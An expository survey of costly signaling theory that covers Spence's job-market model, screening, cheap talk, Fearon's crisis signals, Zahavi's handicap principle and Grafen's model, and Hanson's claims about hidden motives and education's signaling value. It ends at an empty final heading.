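# Costly signaling: why credible signals must be hard to fake

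## Spence's job-market model and the theory that followed, 1973 to 1997

Signaling theory deals with situations in which one party knows something that another wants to know but cannot check. For example, an employer cannot be sure how capable an applicant is, and a government's rivals can only guess whether it would go to war over an ally. Asking is often useless, since the people with the most to hide would give the same answer as everyone else. An action can sometimes be more informative, if it is too expensive or too risky for those who would take it to mislead.

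Economists, biologists and political scientists all rely on this idea, but they have explained it in two ways that are easily confused. One explanation is that a signal is honest because it is costly, and the other is that it is honest because faking it costs more than it gains, in which case the cost to honest senders may not matter much. Spence's job-market model, which launched the economic theory, is simple enough to distinguish the two explanations with arithmetic.

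### An employer who cannot see ability

*Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Michael Spence (1973), begins with an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant is. The employer finds out some time after hiring, perhaps after months of training, so Spence compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer bases the wage on what it can observe, such as education, work history, age, sex and any criminal record.

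Spence divided these observable traits into signals, which the applicant can choose to change, such as education, and indices, which she cannot, such as age. He borrowed both terms from the political scientist Robert Jervis. A changeable trait can become an index in practice if changing it costs far more than it would bring in. Spence's example is house ownership in the loan market, because hardly anyone would buy a house just to look creditworthy.

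Most people look for work too rarely to build a reputation for describing themselves truthfully. In Spence's account, the cost of the signal keeps them honest instead, and this cost includes time and mental strain as well as money. Education can distinguish applicants only if it costs the less productive ones more. This is an example of differential cost, where the same signal costs a less able or dishonest sender more than it costs an able or honest one.

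### The worked example

Spence's example has one employer and two groups of workers. A Group I worker produces 1 and a Group II worker produces 2. Spence assumes that education does not raise productivity, in order to isolate its value as a signal. Acquiring y units of education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2.

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education belongs to Group II and that everyone else belongs to Group I. The employer then pays 2 to people at or above y* and 1 to people below it. Everyone will therefore choose either zero or exactly y* units of education, because any other amount adds cost without raising pay.

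A Group I worker earns 1 with no education and nets 2 - y* with it. She stays out if 1 > 2 - y*, which means y* > 1. A Group II worker also earns 1 with no education, but nets 2 - y*/2 with it. She buys it if 2 - y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. The employer's belief therefore comes true whenever

1 < y* < 2.

Spence called such beliefs self-confirming, because an employer who hires based on them and then watches how the new workers perform finds no reason to revise them. Economists now call this result a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types of sender send different signals, so the signal reveals the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal and it reveals nothing. The MIT economist David Autor, in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, works through the same numbers and adds that the result is the same whether or not employers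 think education makes workers more productive. Educated workers do produce 2, so an employer who learned that schooling hadn't raised their productivity would still have no reason to change the pay scale.

The lower limit of the condition, y* > 1, keeps Group I from faking the signal, because the education would cost them more than the 1 they would gain in wages. The upper limit only ensures that Group II still finds the signal worth buying. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence 1981) gives the condition in general form. If the groups produce f1 and f2 and pay c1 and c2 per unit of education, separation requires a threshold between (f2 - f1)/c1 and (f2 - f1)/c2. As c2 shrinks toward zero, the upper limit rises and the lower limit stays the same. The signal still reveals just as much even though Group II pays almost nothing for it, so its reliability does not come from the honest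 sender's expense.

If education level y costs both groups y, education cannot separate them. Group I forgoes education only if y* > 1, and Group II acquires it only if 2 - y* > 1, which means y* < 1. No value of y* satisfies both conditions, and the same is true for any other cost the groups share. Both groups face the same cost and the same wage gain, so they make the same choice.

Workers in both groups may even choose the same amount of education. If Group I makes up a share q1 of the population, the average worker produces 2 - q1. Suppose the employer pays that average to anyone with y* units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Spence showed that everyone then buys y*, provided y* < 1 - q1. With q1 = 0.5 and y* = 0.4, a Group I worker spends 0.4 to earn 1.5 and nets 1.1, which is more than the 1 she would get without the credential. Group II workers net more still, because education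 costs them less. The requirement is therefore stable, even though every worker bears a cost and the employer learns nothing about who is more productive.

A difference in cost is necessary for separation but does not guarantee it. If education were available only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not reliably deter Group I, and three would cost Group II more than it would gain from the higher wage.

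### What the sorting costs

If nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 2 - q1. Setting that wage beside the separating equilibrium at y* = 1.2, where education costs a Group II worker 0.6, gives these results:

| Group I's share (q1) | Everyone, without signaling | Group I, with signaling | Group II, with signaling | Average, with signaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
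| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.04 |

In the first row everyone loses, including the able workers whom the signal picks out, though nobody is making a mistake. A Group II worker who skipped her education would get 1 rather than the pooled wage of 1.5, because the employer would take her for Group I. In the second row only one worker in ten is able, so the pooled wage is 1.1, and each able worker gains 0.3 by signaling. Spence's condition for Group II to gain is y* < 2q1, and since y* must exceed 1, this is possible only when Group II is a minority. Even then average net income falls, because the money spent on education produces nothing.

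That verdict depends on the assumption that a worker is equally productive wherever the employer puts her. Perri (2014), in *Reconsidering Spence*, quotes Kenneth Arrow's reply to the charge of waste, that sorting people may itself be socially useful. A two-job model in Spence's 1981 paper illustrates this. Group I workers produce 1 in a simple job and 0.2 in a demanding one, Group II workers produce 2 in the demanding job and 0.2 in the simple one, and the groups are of equal size. An employer who cannot tell them apart does best to put everyone in the demanding job, for an average of 1.1. Separation at y* = 1.2 puts each worker in the right job and leaves 1.2 per head after education costs, slightly more than without signaling. Perri found that in such a model signaling tends to raise welfare when able workers are rare and to lower it when they are somewhat more common. Whether real degrees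 work this way is disputed, and Spence himself warned that wages and schooling would look much the same if education built skills or merely rationed good jobs.

### Many equilibria and how to choose among them

Any y* between 1 and 2 is stable, although a threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1 and wastes far more. Spence concluded that men and women with identical abilities and education costs could therefore end up with different returns. If an employer judges each sex on its own record, the men may settle at a threshold of 1.1 and the women at 1.9. An able man then nets 1.45 and an able woman 1.05, without any prejudice on the employer's part, and nothing in the employer's experience would ever correct the difference.

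A wasteful threshold survives because some of the employer's beliefs are never tested. If y* is 1.6, nobody applies with 1.2 units of education, so the employer never sees evidence against the belief that such a person must belong to Group I. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed restrictions on such beliefs, the best known of which is the intuitive criterion. *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), a teaching handout, states that an equilibrium fails if some type would gain from sending an unexpected signal if the receiver then identified it correctly, and no other type could gain from the same signal whatever the receiver concluded.

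This reasoning rules out the threshold of 1.6, where a Group II worker nets 1.2. If an applicant with 1.2 units of education were from Group I, she would net at most 0.8, less than the 1 she could have had with no education. If she is from Group II and the employer recognizes it, she nets 1.4. Only a Group II worker had a reason to get 1.2 units, so the employer should pay her 2. The same argument rules out every threshold above the minimum, leaving the separating equilibrium with the least education, where y* is 1 or slightly above.

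The criterion also eliminates every pooling equilibrium, which is harder to accept. If only a fifth of workers belong to Group I, everyone in a pool with no education earns 1.8. An applicant with 0.3 units of education could net 1.85 if she is from Group II but at most 1.7 if she is from Group I, so by the same reasoning she can separate herself from the pool. As others do the same, the pool breaks up, and Group II ends up in the separating equilibrium with the least education, where its members net 1.5 instead of 1.8. Perri describes a later refinement by Mailath and colleagues, the undefeated equilibrium of 1993, which keeps the pool whenever Group II does better in it than in that separating equilibrium. With Spence's numbers, this happens whenever Group II is the majority. Theorists have not settled on one test. MIT's 2024 lecture slides on signaling list several alternatives, including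 models in which the receiver sees the signal with some noise, so that no level of it comes as a complete surprise.

### When the uninformed side moves first

The textbook chapter *Signalling* (1993) defines signaling in the strict sense as the case where the informed party acts first. For example, the worker picks her education and the employer responds. In screening, the uninformed party acts first. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), studied insurers who cannot tell risky customers from safe ones. These insurers offer a menu of policies, and customers sort themselves by the policies they choose.

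Suppose an insurer takes $150 off the premium for anyone who agrees to pay the first $1,000 of a claim. A driver with a 30% chance of an accident expects to pay $300 under this clause and refuses, while a driver with a 5% chance expects to pay $50 and accepts. (Risk aversion would change the figures but not the principle.) The discount separates the two types, as y* does in Spence's model, because it lies between their expected costs. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model of competing insurers, a policy that pools everyone cannot last, because a rival can always design one that attracts only the safe customers. When risky customers are few enough, there may be no stable set of policies at all.

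### Talk that costs nothing

Messages can be informative even without the costly signals of Spence's model. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and carries no built-in penalty for falsehood. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argued that its value depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. In their example, a job applicant named Sally knows her ability, but the firm does not. If able people enjoy a demanding job and less able people find it miserable, Sally can say which she is, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, the firm learns nothing from her claim.

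Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled the cases in between, where the sender's interests overlap with the receiver's without matching them. Suppose Sally's ability, t, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the firm sets her pay and workload to suit the ability it thinks she has. Sally would like the firm to overestimate her by 0.1, which would raise her pay, but not by more, because she would then be given work she could not do. In the standard version, set out in MIT's slides on cheap talk, the firm's loss from acting on an estimate a is (t - a)² and Sally's is (t + b - a)², where b is her bias, here 0.1.

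Sally cannot credibly report her exact ability. If the firm took her number at face value, she would add 0.1, and if the firm subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add 0.2. Suppose instead that she can say only "lower" or "higher" than 0.3. If she says "lower," the firm assumes 0.15, the middle of that range, and if she says "higher," it assumes 0.65. If her true ability is 0.2, she would like the firm to believe 0.3. Saying "lower" puts the firm's estimate 0.15 below that, and saying "higher" puts it 0.35 above. She therefore tells the truth, because the only exaggeration available is much larger than the one she wants. The line falls at 0.3 because at exactly that ability both answers miss the estimate she wants by the same amount, 0.25.

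Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender in their model always reports only a range. Under some further assumptions, the closer the two sides' interests, the more the talk can convey. In the example, a bias of 0.05 allows three ranges, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows none. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found and repaired errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem stands. Informative talk is still not guaranteed. Farrell and Rabin note that there is always another equilibrium in which the firm ignores whatever Sally says and she has no reason to say anything meaningful. When talk does inform, Sally pays nothing to send her message, and she is honest because a lie, if believed, would hurt her more than it helped.

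### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) asked how a government can convince a rival that it would fight, and distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, and it bears those costs when it sends the signal, whatever happens afterwards. Or it can tie its hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish it for abandoning. It then bears a cost only if it later breaks its word or proves wrong. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces both kinds to Spence, who in 1976 discussed his original kind of signal alongside contracts whose terms depend on what the buyer later finds out about quality. A warranty is a familiar example of such a contract, since it costs the seller much more on a bad product than on a sound one.

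The two kinds of signal deter a bluffer differently. Mobilizing an army may cost a bluffing government just as much as a determined one. In Spence's example, equal costs prevented separation because both groups stood to gain the same wage. Governments, however, may value the disputed territory differently, and the one that values it more will spend more to keep it. A tied-hands signal is designed to cost a bluffer more. A government that means its threat does not expect to back down, so it expects little or no penalty for making the threat, while a bluffer faces the whole penalty if the rival calls the bluff.

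Fearon analyzed a game for each kind and found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either, and that they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. He called it a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not hold in every real crisis. Slantchev offered a partial answer in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005). Mobilization costs money regardless of the outcome and also improves the odds of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. Bluffing becomes possible again in a model with both effects.

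Fearon acknowledged that pure cases are rare, and Quek argued that the list lacked two kinds of cost. Installment costs are those the sender commits to bear over time, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are those the sender bears at once but can offset later by following through. Quek then tested all four kinds in experiments on how credible people found a signal. High costs of every kind made a signal more credible. Low costs, except for the reducible kind, made it no more credible than a costless signal. This is roughly what Spence's threshold would predict when a cost is too small to deter a bluffer.

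## Zahavi's handicap principle and its critics in biology, 1975 to 2026

A peacock's train makes him easier for predators to see and slower to escape them. Charles Darwin argued that such ornaments could still evolve if they won a male enough extra mates, but he could not explain why females preferred them. The preference is odd because a peahen who picks a long-trained male may have sons who inherit the same disadvantage.

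### The train as a test

In *Mate Selection*, the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi (1975) proposed that peahens prefer males with long trains because the trains are a burden. He called the train a handicap and compared it to a test. A male with a long train has survived in spite of it, so a female who chooses him gets a proven survivor. Suppose half of all young males are strong and half are weak, and that without trains 90% of the strong and 80% of the weak would live to breed. Only 53% of the survivors would be strong. If long trains cut survival to 80% for the strong and 20% for the weak, 80% of the survivors would be strong.

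Zahavi conceded that a female would do even better with a strong male who had no train, but she could not recognize him. A harmless ornament would not help her for long either, because weak males could come to carry it too. He offered peacocks, singing warblers and other cases as illustrations of the idea, not as proof.

He later made the bolder claim, in a 1997 book with Avishag Zahavi, that "the waste itself" makes an advertisement reliable, a passage Penn and Számadó (2019) quote at length in *The Handicap Principle*. An animal that wastes energy proves it has energy to spare, whereas a weak animal could manage an efficient display as well as a strong one. This would explain both why displays are so extravagant and why females can trust them. Zahavi called it the handicap principle and applied it to all signals, even those between cells of the same body. He also held that signals evolve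 under a special kind of selection that favors waste over efficiency, though he never explained how it works.

Most theorists were unconvinced. John Maynard Smith objected in 1976 that a choosy female's sons inherit the handicap along with the good genes, and that verbal argument could not settle whether the benefit of the genes outweighed the harm of the handicap. He and others built genetic models of Zahavi's idea, and the handicap mechanism failed in all of them. Richard Dawkins added that if females favored burdens for being burdens, selection should produce males with one leg and one eye. As late as 1986, Mark Kirkpatrick published a paper titled *The handicap mechanism of sexual selection does not work*.

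In 1977 Zahavi proposed a different mechanism, in which males adjust their displays to their own condition and a display of a given size costs a strong male less than a weak one. He later described a reliable signal as one that costs a cheater more than an honest individual. This is differential cost, and it does not require waste. Spence had already put it at the center of his job-market model.

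### Grafen's model

The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen gave the 1977 proposal a mathematical form in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). In the model, females cannot see a male's quality. Each male sets his level of advertising according to his quality, and females use the advertising to estimate it. A higher estimate brings him more mates, but more advertising lowers his chance of survival. Grafen looked for a pair of rules, one for advertising and one for judging it, such that neither sex could gain by breaking its rule.

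In his worked example a male's fitness is

p^r × q^a,

where p^r stands for the number of mates he gets if he survives, and q^a for his chance of surviving. The number r measures how strongly females favor the males they judge best. Each extra unit of advertising multiplies a male's chance of survival by q. A male with a quality of 0.8 therefore keeps 80% of his previous chance, while one with a quality of 0.4 keeps only 40%.

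At equilibrium the worst males, with quality q0, advertise at the minimum level of 1, and everyone else advertises at

a = 1 - r × ln(ln q / ln q0).

With r = 3 and q0 = 0.2, a male of quality 0.4 advertises at about 2.7 and one of quality 0.8 at about 6.9. If the weaker male copied the stronger one, females would overrate him and he could expect eight times as many mates. But his chance of surviving to meet them would fall from 8.5% to under 0.2%, so he would leave only about a sixth as many offspring as he would by advertising honestly.

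Grafen also proved more generally that better males advertise more only if the cost of a small increase in advertising, relative to the gain from a slightly better assessment, is smaller for them than for worse males. Conversely, he argued that any stable signal of quality must be honest, costly, and costlier for worse males. In a second version of the model, females preferred the males most likely to survive after advertising had reduced their chances. Advertising was less extreme but still honest, which seemed to answer part of Maynard Smith's objection. Penn and Számadó note, however, that a later model by Nöldeke and Samuelson had a signaling equilibrium only when females did not bear the cost of male advertising.

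Biologists understandably took this as a vindication of Zahavi. In the example, honest advertising cuts the best male's chance of survival from 80% to 21%. Grafen declared Zahavi's major claims "thus vindicated" and wrote that a signal "is selected because it reduces the fitness of its bearer." He qualified this in the next sentence, explaining that the signal reduces one component of fitness and more than makes up for it in another. Maynard Smith apologized to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society, and Dawkins revised his verdict in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*.

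### Honest signals that cost nothing

Penn and Számadó accept Grafen's mathematics but deny that it supports the handicap principle. In the example, the weaker male doesn't copy the stronger one because he would lose more than he gained from the extra advertising. How much the stronger male loses by advertising doesn't affect that decision.

Suppose that in Spence's job-market example the wages are still 1 and 2 and the threshold, y*, is 1.5, but education costs Group II nothing while Group I still pays y. A Group I worker would net 0.5 with the education and gets 1 without it, so she stays out. A Group II worker gets 2 with it and 1 without it, so she enrolls. The signal is therefore honest, even though it costs the workers who send it nothing. If they enjoyed the course and valued that at 0.2, they would net 2.2, and the signal would be just as reliable.

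Nor is cost sufficient, as the case of equal education costs showed.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, showed that the same holds across a wide class of models. Suppose a chick signals for an amount of food, z, when its parent would do best to give z*. The chick's benefit, B(z), is still rising at z*, so it would like more. The question is what signaling must add to or subtract from the chick's fitness, T(z), to make z* the best request. Leaving out smaller terms, the answer is

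T(z) = D - B′(z\*)(z - z\*) - (½B″(z\*) + ε)(z - z\*)²,

where ε is any positive number. The middle term cancels what the chick would gain by asking for slightly more. Adding T to B leaves a total fitness of

B(z\*) + D - ε(z - z\*)²,

which is highest at z = z\*, whatever the value of D. But D is exactly what signaling costs or gives an honest chick. It can be negative, zero or positive without affecting the chick's incentive to be honest. The result also holds where the components of fitness multiply, as in Grafen's model. Penn and Számadó trace the positive costs in Grafen's conclusions to a separate assumption, that the worst males pay nothing to signal. They consider it realistic, but honesty does not depend on it.

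*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) proposes replacing the handicap principle with signaling trade-off theory, which considers what a sender gains and loses by giving a stronger signal. A signal is informative when this trade-off differs between types of sender, because they then choose different signals. Types that face the same trade-off choose the same signal, so an edible butterfly can copy a toxic one's wing pattern if the pattern involves the same trade-off for both.

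### Need, punishment and physical limits

The trade-off can also differ because some senders have more to gain. In H. C. J. Godfray's 1990s models of begging chicks, begging costs the same whatever the chick's condition, but food is worth more to a hungry one. If begging costs 2 and the food is worth 3 to a hungry chick and 1 to a well-fed one, only the hungry chick begs. Biologists call this a differential benefit. It resembles the case of two governments that pay the same to mobilize but value the disputed territory differently.

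When a cheat stands to gain something, the critics' claim that honesty needs no cost can hold only if cheating costs more than honest signaling. Otherwise, the cost must exceed 1 to deter the well-fed chick, and the hungry chick has to bear it too.

Punishment is one way to bring that about. Penn and Számadó describe a 1985 model by Magnus Enquist, in which two animals compete for food and each can signal strength or weakness at no cost. A weak animal that signals strength takes food from other weak animals without a fight, but it risks a fight with a strong one. If the danger outweighs the extra food, weak animals do best to signal weakness. The signal works like Fearon's tied hands, since a bluffer suffers only when a rival calls the bluff.

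Physical limits may also keep signals honest. Biologists use the word "index" for a signal that such limits make impossible to fake, whereas Spence used it for a trait the sender cannot change. The standard example is the roar of a red deer stag. Its pitch structure depends on the length of his vocal tract, so it may reveal his size. Számadó and colleagues (2025) reply that such limits remain untested, and that it is hard to tell a stag that cannot fake a roar from one that would lose by faking it. They add that a physical limit explains why a stag cannot cheat today, but not why evolution has left the limit in place.

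### What the experiments measured

In 1982 Malte Andersson shortened the tails of some male widowbirds and lengthened those of others, and found that females favored the males with lengthened tails. Számadó and colleagues argue that this directly contradicts the handicap principle, because a long tail was a good investment and not a waste. That seems too strong, because Zahavi also expected long tails to attract mates, so the result does not distinguish his theory from theirs. The lengthened tails were in effect fakes, so their success shows what a cheat could gain. To measure how much cheating reduces survival, an experimenter would have to give weak and strong males equally long tails and compare how many of each survived.

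Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, tested whether extra begging harms nestlings. They took two spotless starling nestlings from each of 29 nests in central Spain and fed both the same amount over two days. One got its food as soon as it gaped, while the other had to keep begging for up to two minutes more per hourly session. The nestlings made to beg longer had begging bouts averaging 34 seconds, against 9 seconds for their nestmates, and begged for 1.7 times as long per hour as nestlings in the wild. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 14 measures of health, including weight, a stress hormone, seven measures of immune function and five of oxidative stress.

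Earlier experiments had repeatedly found that begging weakened immune responses. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues suspect that many of them stressed the begging chicks by handling or stimulating them more, a problem they avoided by treating each pair alike. Their result counts against the part of Godfray's theory in which begging harms a chick's own health. But the sample of 58 nestlings was too small to rule out small effects, and two days of begging on a good diet may not show how begging affects a chick that is short of food. The experiment also did not test whether the noise might attract predators or whether siblings might go hungry.

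The experiment also did not measure what the extra begging would have gained, so it cannot show whether exaggeration benefits the chick. The experimenters note that their finding fits trade-off theory, which allows honest signals to be free. This is weak support, because the theory allows them to have almost any cost. If begging is also free for a well-fed chick, something else must stop it from asking for more, such as parents ignoring excessive begging or the harm to its siblings.

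Számadó and colleagues tested the two theories more directly in a laboratory game with human players. They assigned senders high or low quality and let them send a weak or strong signal to request a resource. Across nine treatments, they varied whether the strong signal cost high-quality senders money, was free or paid them. They also varied whether switching to it carried no penalty, the same penalty for everyone, or a larger one for low-quality senders. Signals were honest whenever low-quality senders faced the larger penalty, even if high-quality senders made money by signaling, but cost alone did not produce honesty. The game shows that people respond to these incentives as the theory predicts, but not which incentives animals face in the wild, because the experimenters set the payoffs.

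### A dispute partly about words

Many biologists who still speak of handicaps would accept most of this. They use the word to mean Grafen's differential cost, or costly signaling in general, rather than Zahavi's claim about waste. Jay Biernaskie and coauthors wrote in 2014 that the potential cost of faking a signal is the fundamental aspect of costly signaling theory, whether or not honest senders bear much cost. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (2018), Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen looked at traits that revealed quality before animals used them as signals. They concluded that the same general theory explains both handicaps and effectively cost-free signals, which differ in how the traits started out. The critique does not challenge the mechanism that these biologists call a handicap.

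Számadó and colleagues say their objection is about more than terminology. They point out that biologists spent decades measuring how much energy displays use, and that these measurements cannot show why a signal is honest unless researchers also measure what the signaler would gain from a stronger signal. This criticism of research practice is fair whatever the theory is called. The disagreement about mechanism is over Zahavi's claim that waste produces honesty, and the models favor the critics.

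Biologists can still ask why honest displays in nature so often take a lot of resources. In *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, Fromhage and Henshaw (2022) offer an answer without any special assumption about which males lose more by displaying. Each male in their model divides a budget of resources between attracting mates and staying alive. An extra eyespot uses the same amount for every peacock, but that amount is a larger share of the budget for a peacock with fewer resources.

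The outcome depends on how survival and mating success combine to determine fitness. In Spence's model, a worker's payoff is the wage minus the cost of education. For a male animal, survival and mating success multiply, because he leaves no offspring if he dies before breeding or never mates. In one of Fromhage and Henshaw's examples, males with budgets of 1 and 2 would both put 0.36 into signaling if the two parts were added, so the signal would not show which had more. When the parts multiply, the same males put in about 0.43 and 0.69. Richer males gain by putting more into both survival and signaling, much as a rectangle gains the most area when its shorter side grows.

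Signals can still become dishonest in this model if each investment in survival brings a much larger return than the last. The best males may then put their resources into living longer and signal less than lower-quality males. Fromhage and Henshaw think this is unlikely when the investment improves a male's chance of reaching breeding age, because that chance cannot exceed 100%, but harder to rule out when it lengthens his breeding life. They did not model how female preferences evolve.

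Their model also assumes that a male has a future to protect. But male fruit flies with parasites court more, and underfed male sticklebacks develop brighter breeding colors, apparently in a last effort to reproduce. These males are unlikely to live much longer, so they lose less by exaggerating a signal than a healthy male would.

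## Hanson's signaling explanations and the case for bets, 1990s to 2026

The economist Robin Hanson argues that in much of their behavior, people act to impress others while sincerely believing that they have a better reason. Such behavior falls between that of Spence's workers, who know why they go to school, and the growth of a peacock's train, which involves no intention. Thorstein Veblen had argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that the rich waste money conspicuously to prove that they have it. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that art, humor and elaborate language evolved largely as courtship displays.

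### What "X is not about Y" means

In *Politics isn't about Policy* (2008), Hanson listed 14 claims of the form "X isn't about Y," including that medicine isn't about health and school isn't about learning. He meant that Y is the function people usually give for X, but some other function drives more of the behavior, so patients may still care about their health. Hanson often thinks the other function is signaling, but it doesn't have to be.

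In the essay, Hanson defends only the claim about politics. High school students eagerly elect class presidents with little idea of what a president could change, because the result shows which social group has the most status. Hanson thinks adult politics is similar. News coverage dwells on candidates' personalities and friends, and voters treat policies mainly as clues to whom a candidate respects. On this view, people support nationalized medicine to make the poor and sick feel cared for, and deregulation to show respect for business owners. He says this would explain why so few people care about reforms that might produce better-informed policies.

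Much of this has a more ordinary explanation. A single vote almost never decides an election, so even a voter who cares only about policy has little reason to study it, and a candidate's character is an easy clue to what the candidate would do. Hanson mentioned the point about character and said he didn't believe it, but he offered no test. Ballots are also secret, so a vote can impress the neighbors only if the voter tells them about it, and that claim is easy to fake.

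### Motives that people hide from themselves

People often object to Hanson that their own politics is about policy. He replied in *'About' Isn't About You* that he was describing people in general, not accusing anyone, so one exception is weak evidence against his claim. But if nearly everyone feels like an exception, Hanson has to explain why.

Hanson's explanation is self-deception. Arjun Panickssery's collection of Hanson's essays, *Our Motives*, includes two early versions of the argument. The first, from 2006, compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which finds high-minded reasons for decisions made for profit. The second, *Homo Hypocritus* (2010), offers an evolutionary account. Nomadic foragers punish bragging, giving orders and other attempts at dominance, sometimes with exile or death. Their rules have vague boundaries, so a clever person can gain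 by staying just inside them or by arguing that an act doesn't count. Because groups also punish deliberate evasion, people who bend the rules without realizing it have an advantage. Hanson thinks this explains large human brains better than Miller's courtship theory, partly because polygamous species tend to have smaller brains.

*The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which Hanson wrote with Kevin Simler, extends the argument to charity, medicine, education and other parts of life. Its central idea is that people hide selfish motives from themselves to hide them better from others. Someone who believes her own story doesn't have to remember a lie or worry about looking nervous. This makes a false account of one's motives easier to give, so listeners learn more from what people do than from the reasons they offer.

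Hanson has some evidence that people misjudge themselves. In a study he described in 2009, people recorded a one-minute television commercial, watched it and rated their own personalities. Strangers' ratings, based on the recordings, matched the results of an indirect test of extraversion, but the speakers' own ratings didn't, even when they had a financial incentive. This shows that people can miss something about themselves that others see, but not that they miss it because it helps them socially.

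The theory is also awkward to test because, if people sincerely deny their hidden motives, their denials can't count against it. A fair test needs evidence that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves.

### Does school pay because of what it teaches?

In *The Case against Education* (2018), Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, relied heavily on wages as evidence for the claim that school isn't about learning. He pointed to sheepskin effects, the extra pay that people get for finishing a degree compared with doing the same amount of study without earning one. In the average study he reviewed, the final year of college raised pay by more than twice as much as the first three years combined. Colleges don't save their most useful teaching for the last year, so Caplan concluded that employers mostly pay for proof that a graduate is intelligent, hard-working and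 willing to conform. He attributed about 80% of education's effect on pay to signaling.

However, people who finish college may differ from those who drop out in ways an employer would notice without seeing a diploma. To find out what the credential itself is worth, researchers need to compare people who have the same skills but differ in whether they hold it.

John Tyler, Richard Murnane and John Willett did this in 2000 with the GED, an American certificate for people who left high school without a diploma. States had different passing scores, so the same score earned a certificate in one state but not in another. The certificate raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10% to 19%, but had no statistically significant effect on the earnings of minority dropouts.

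Damon Clark and Paco Martorell (2014) compared students in Texas and Florida who barely passed or barely failed the exams required for a high school diploma. The two groups had nearly the same skills, but those who passed were more likely to get the diploma. If employers could see only the diploma, they would pay a graduate who barely passed as much as an average graduate, so earnings should jump at the passing score. Clark and Martorell found little evidence of a jump. Christopher Jepsen, Peter Mueser and Kenneth Troske (2016) also found no significant effect of the GED on employment or earnings, after accounting for retakes of the test.

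These results suggest that employers of such workers learn what they need in other ways, or don't pay much attention to the diploma. They are weaker evidence about universities. Andy Feng and Georg Graetz (2017) compared British graduates on either side of the cutoffs for degree classes, the overall grades for a degree. Narrowly reaching an upper second raised expected wages by 7%, and narrowly reaching a first raised them by 3%.

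Gaurab Aryal, Manudeep Bhuller and Fabian Lange (2022) estimated how much of the return to schooling comes from signaling, using a Norwegian reform that lengthened compulsory schooling at different times in different places. Employers who don't know why a young worker stayed in school longer may credit her with the ability that usually goes with more education. As they see her work, her pay moves toward what she produces. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange estimated that an extra year of school raised productivity by 5% and gave the worker a lifetime return of 7.2%, so they attributed about 30% of the return to signaling.

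That share is substantial but far below Caplan's 80%. For pay, it also counts against Hanson's claim, which requires the hidden function to matter more than the professed one. The share may be larger for university degrees than for compulsory schooling. Students may also attend for reasons other than pay, which none of these studies measured.

### A theory that explains too much

In *An illicit theory of costly signaling*, the researcher Katja Grace agrees that much behavior is probably signaling, but objects that the theory does not predict which signals people will use. She says she could only guess, from what she knows about people and holidays, whether a middle-class Tahitian man would want his colleagues to think he was well traveled, and whether he would show them photographs. The theory would explain the photographs if he showed them, but it would also explain many behaviors that don't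 exist.

One of Hanson's own examples relies on an explanation from outside signaling theory. In a 2021 essay in *Our Motives*, he argued that people buy homes with views they rarely enjoy, and boats they rarely use, partly to show that they can afford them. He then asked why people don't also pay an annual fee for unlimited food or clothes, which would show off wealth in the same way. His answer, which may be right, was that such businesses take time to build up.

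Grace narrows the theory by suggesting that people use covert signals mainly for messages they aren't supposed to send, such as those about their wealth or status. People usually trust what others tell them because liars risk being caught and punished, and this risk can protect almost any message. Where it is too weak, people can use open credentials such as a taxi driver's license. But an open boast would break the rules, and a deniable hint is hard to punish if it proves false, so something else has to make the hint believable. Grace's account predicts that people will display what they cannot politely say, but it doesn't predict which display the Tahitian man would choose, and she says her reasons are mostly theoretical. Her account would also class degrees as open credentials, since graduates list them on their résumés.

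A separate complaint is that people apply the word "signaling" to acts that would cost an insincere person no more than a sincere one. Hanson's own usage permits this. In *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* (2013), he described signaling as covert or indirect sharing of information, without mentioning cost. Under that definition a slogan on a T-shirt is a signal, but the definition doesn't explain why anyone should believe it. The T-shirt would work like Spence's education only if wearing it cost people who reject the slogan more than people who accept it, perhaps by alienating their friends, or benefited them less.

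The opposite mistake is to assume that anything costly is an honest signal. Zahavi's critics warned against this in biology, and the anthropologist Lee Cronk did the same for research on people. *Content, cost and context*, a review of research on human signaling, makes the related criticism that most studies have looked at obviously costly acts, such as monument building and dramatic religious devotion, and have probably overlooked less costly signals that are also reliable.

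### "They're just signaling"

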